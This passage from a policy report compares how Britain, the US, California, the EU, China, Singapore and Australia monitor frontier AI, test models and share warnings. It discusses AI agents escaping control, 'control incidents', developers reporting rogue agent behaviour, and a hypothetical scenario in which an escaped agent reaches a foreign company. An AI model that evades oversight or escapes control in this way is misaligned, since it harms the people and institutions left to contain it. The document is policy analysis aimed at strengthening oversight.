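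In an earlier exchange, in February, an MP asked what safeguards existed against "rogue sentient AI". MDDI (2026) replied that the government had not studied sentient AI and was concentrating on access limits, monitoring and human oversight. Those are suitable defences against ordinary agents, which can do damage without being sentient. But because the question was about sentient AI, the ministry could answer it without assessing how likely that damage was.

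Australia, another country without a leading AI developer, announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to monitor and test new systems and share what it learned. The institute advises regulators, who act under existing laws. In May 2026 it agreed to work with AISI on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. Australian researchers had already taken part in a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025. The exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security. The participating countries published their methods, so another country could repeat the tests on a model it was allowed to use.

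| | Who watches | What developers must show | Is autonomous harm a named risk? | What a warning sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | CAIRF and AISI | Nothing before release; access is voluntary | Yes, in an unpublished register | A briefing to ministers, with no duty to act |
| United States, federal | CAISSI and a White House task force | Nothing by law; voluntary tests and audits | Yes, in voluntary incident guidance | A request to report and fix the problem |
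| California | Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, incidents, internal-use risk summaries | Yes, in law | A report to the state, with fines for not filing it |
| European Union | AI Office and scientific panel | Documents, test results and, on demand, the model | Yes, in the Code of Practice | A possible investigation, restriction or recall |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Security assessment of some public services | Yes, in guidance | Fast reports from network operators |
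| Singapore | CSA | Nothing specific to frontier models | Only as a future cyber threat | Advice or orders to infrastructure owners |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute and regulators | Nothing specific to frontier models | Partly, within general work on AI risks | Advice to regulators |

### How does the *International AI Safety Report* work?

Governments that cannot test models themselves can turn to the *International AI Safety Report* for reliable evidence. The report began at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The British government commissioned it, and AISI coordinated the first edition. According to DSIT, a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations oversees the work.

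The writers are mostly researchers, and they summarise existing studies. The panel's members comment on drafts, so governments can object to a passage, but the writers have the final say. They make no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for countries with very different policies to accept the same account of the evidence.

The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. Even so, the 2026 edition came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The report is a good place to learn what researchers know and where they disagree, but it cannot warn of new dangers as they arise, because its writers depend largely on published work and have no power to inspect a company's records.

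### What does the network of institutes share?

AISI and its foreign counterparts belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with members including the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. Shared methods make it easier to compare warnings from different institutes.

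Some members also test models together. Britain and the United States jointly examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The American centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, another downloadable Chinese model. Institutes can test such models without an agreement with the developer.

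Such tests also show that open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The network's published work is about measurement. It does not include a shared system that requires institutes to warn one another when a model fails a test or agents escape. Institutes may share such warnings privately, but Singapore's account of Mythos suggests that membership does not give an institute access to another member's tests.

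### What does Britain want from the G20?

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would supplement this technical work with a political agreement that includes prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Few other details are public. On 27 November the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that the government would set out its full priorities after the G20 summit in Miami.

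The G20's clear advantage over the network of institutes is that China is a member. AI agents can cross borders in seconds, so a British official may one day need an operator in China to switch off a computer. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree. Singapore, which depends more than most countries on warnings from others, is not a member.

The United States would probably resist a binding duty to let independent experts inspect its companies, because CAISI's remit includes protecting American technology from foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. It seems more likely to support prompt reporting, since the Trump administration has already told developers to report rogue behaviour and its agencies have published a definition of what to report.

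Britain could start with that part. G20 members could adopt the American definition of a control incident, name an office that answers at any hour, and promise to warn any country whose organisations an agent has reached. China would have to do the same. Such an agreement would not prevent an escape, but it would help in cases like the hypothetical weekend scenario, where nobody had a clear duty to warn the Singapore company.

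### What does each arrangement give up?

Legal power and technical skill are often held by different bodies. California's reports go to an office known mainly for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, which will need specialists to judge whether a developer's account is complete. AISI and CAISSI have testers who could make that judgment, but they cannot require developers to provide the account. A regulator may therefore accept a reassuring document that a good tester would have questioned if they had been able to see it.

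The EU has the best answer to this on paper, because the Commission can appoint outside experts and give them access that a developer cannot refuse. Britain could copy it without turning AISI into a regulator by giving a separate body the power to demand access to a model and having AISI carry out the test. AISI might then lose some of the informal cooperation it now gets from developers.

It is harder to decide what to keep secret and what to share as a warning to others. Developers will not send versions of their models with weakened safeguards to a body that might leak them. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, but is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

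Singapore's experience with Mythos illustrates why other governments need access to test results. Its ministry was relying on published evaluations, and AISI had published one of Mythos's cyber abilities only weeks before. If AISI had kept its results private, Singapore would have known less about a model that might affect its banks and power stations. Testers can usually publish what a model achieved without publishing how, and send the sensitive details to other governments in confidence. They should do both quickly by default.

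Independence can also conflict with access. CAISSI both tests the American AI industry's systems and serves as its main contact in government, and part of its job is to promote American standards abroad. The auditors under the White House Accord will have inside access to the companies that hired them. AISI has no commercial role, but it depends on developers' goodwill and now shares a department with officials who promote AI. In each case, the people with the most access to a company have some reason to avoid a quarrel with it.

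Outsiders such as the EU's scientific panel have less to lose by raising an alarm than testers who work closely with developers, but they may learn of a danger late. Governments can reduce the testers' reliance on developers' goodwill by giving them a legal right of access and letting them publish their conclusions without the developer's consent. A company could still fairly ask to remove trade secrets and details that could help attackers, provided that someone else decided what qualified.
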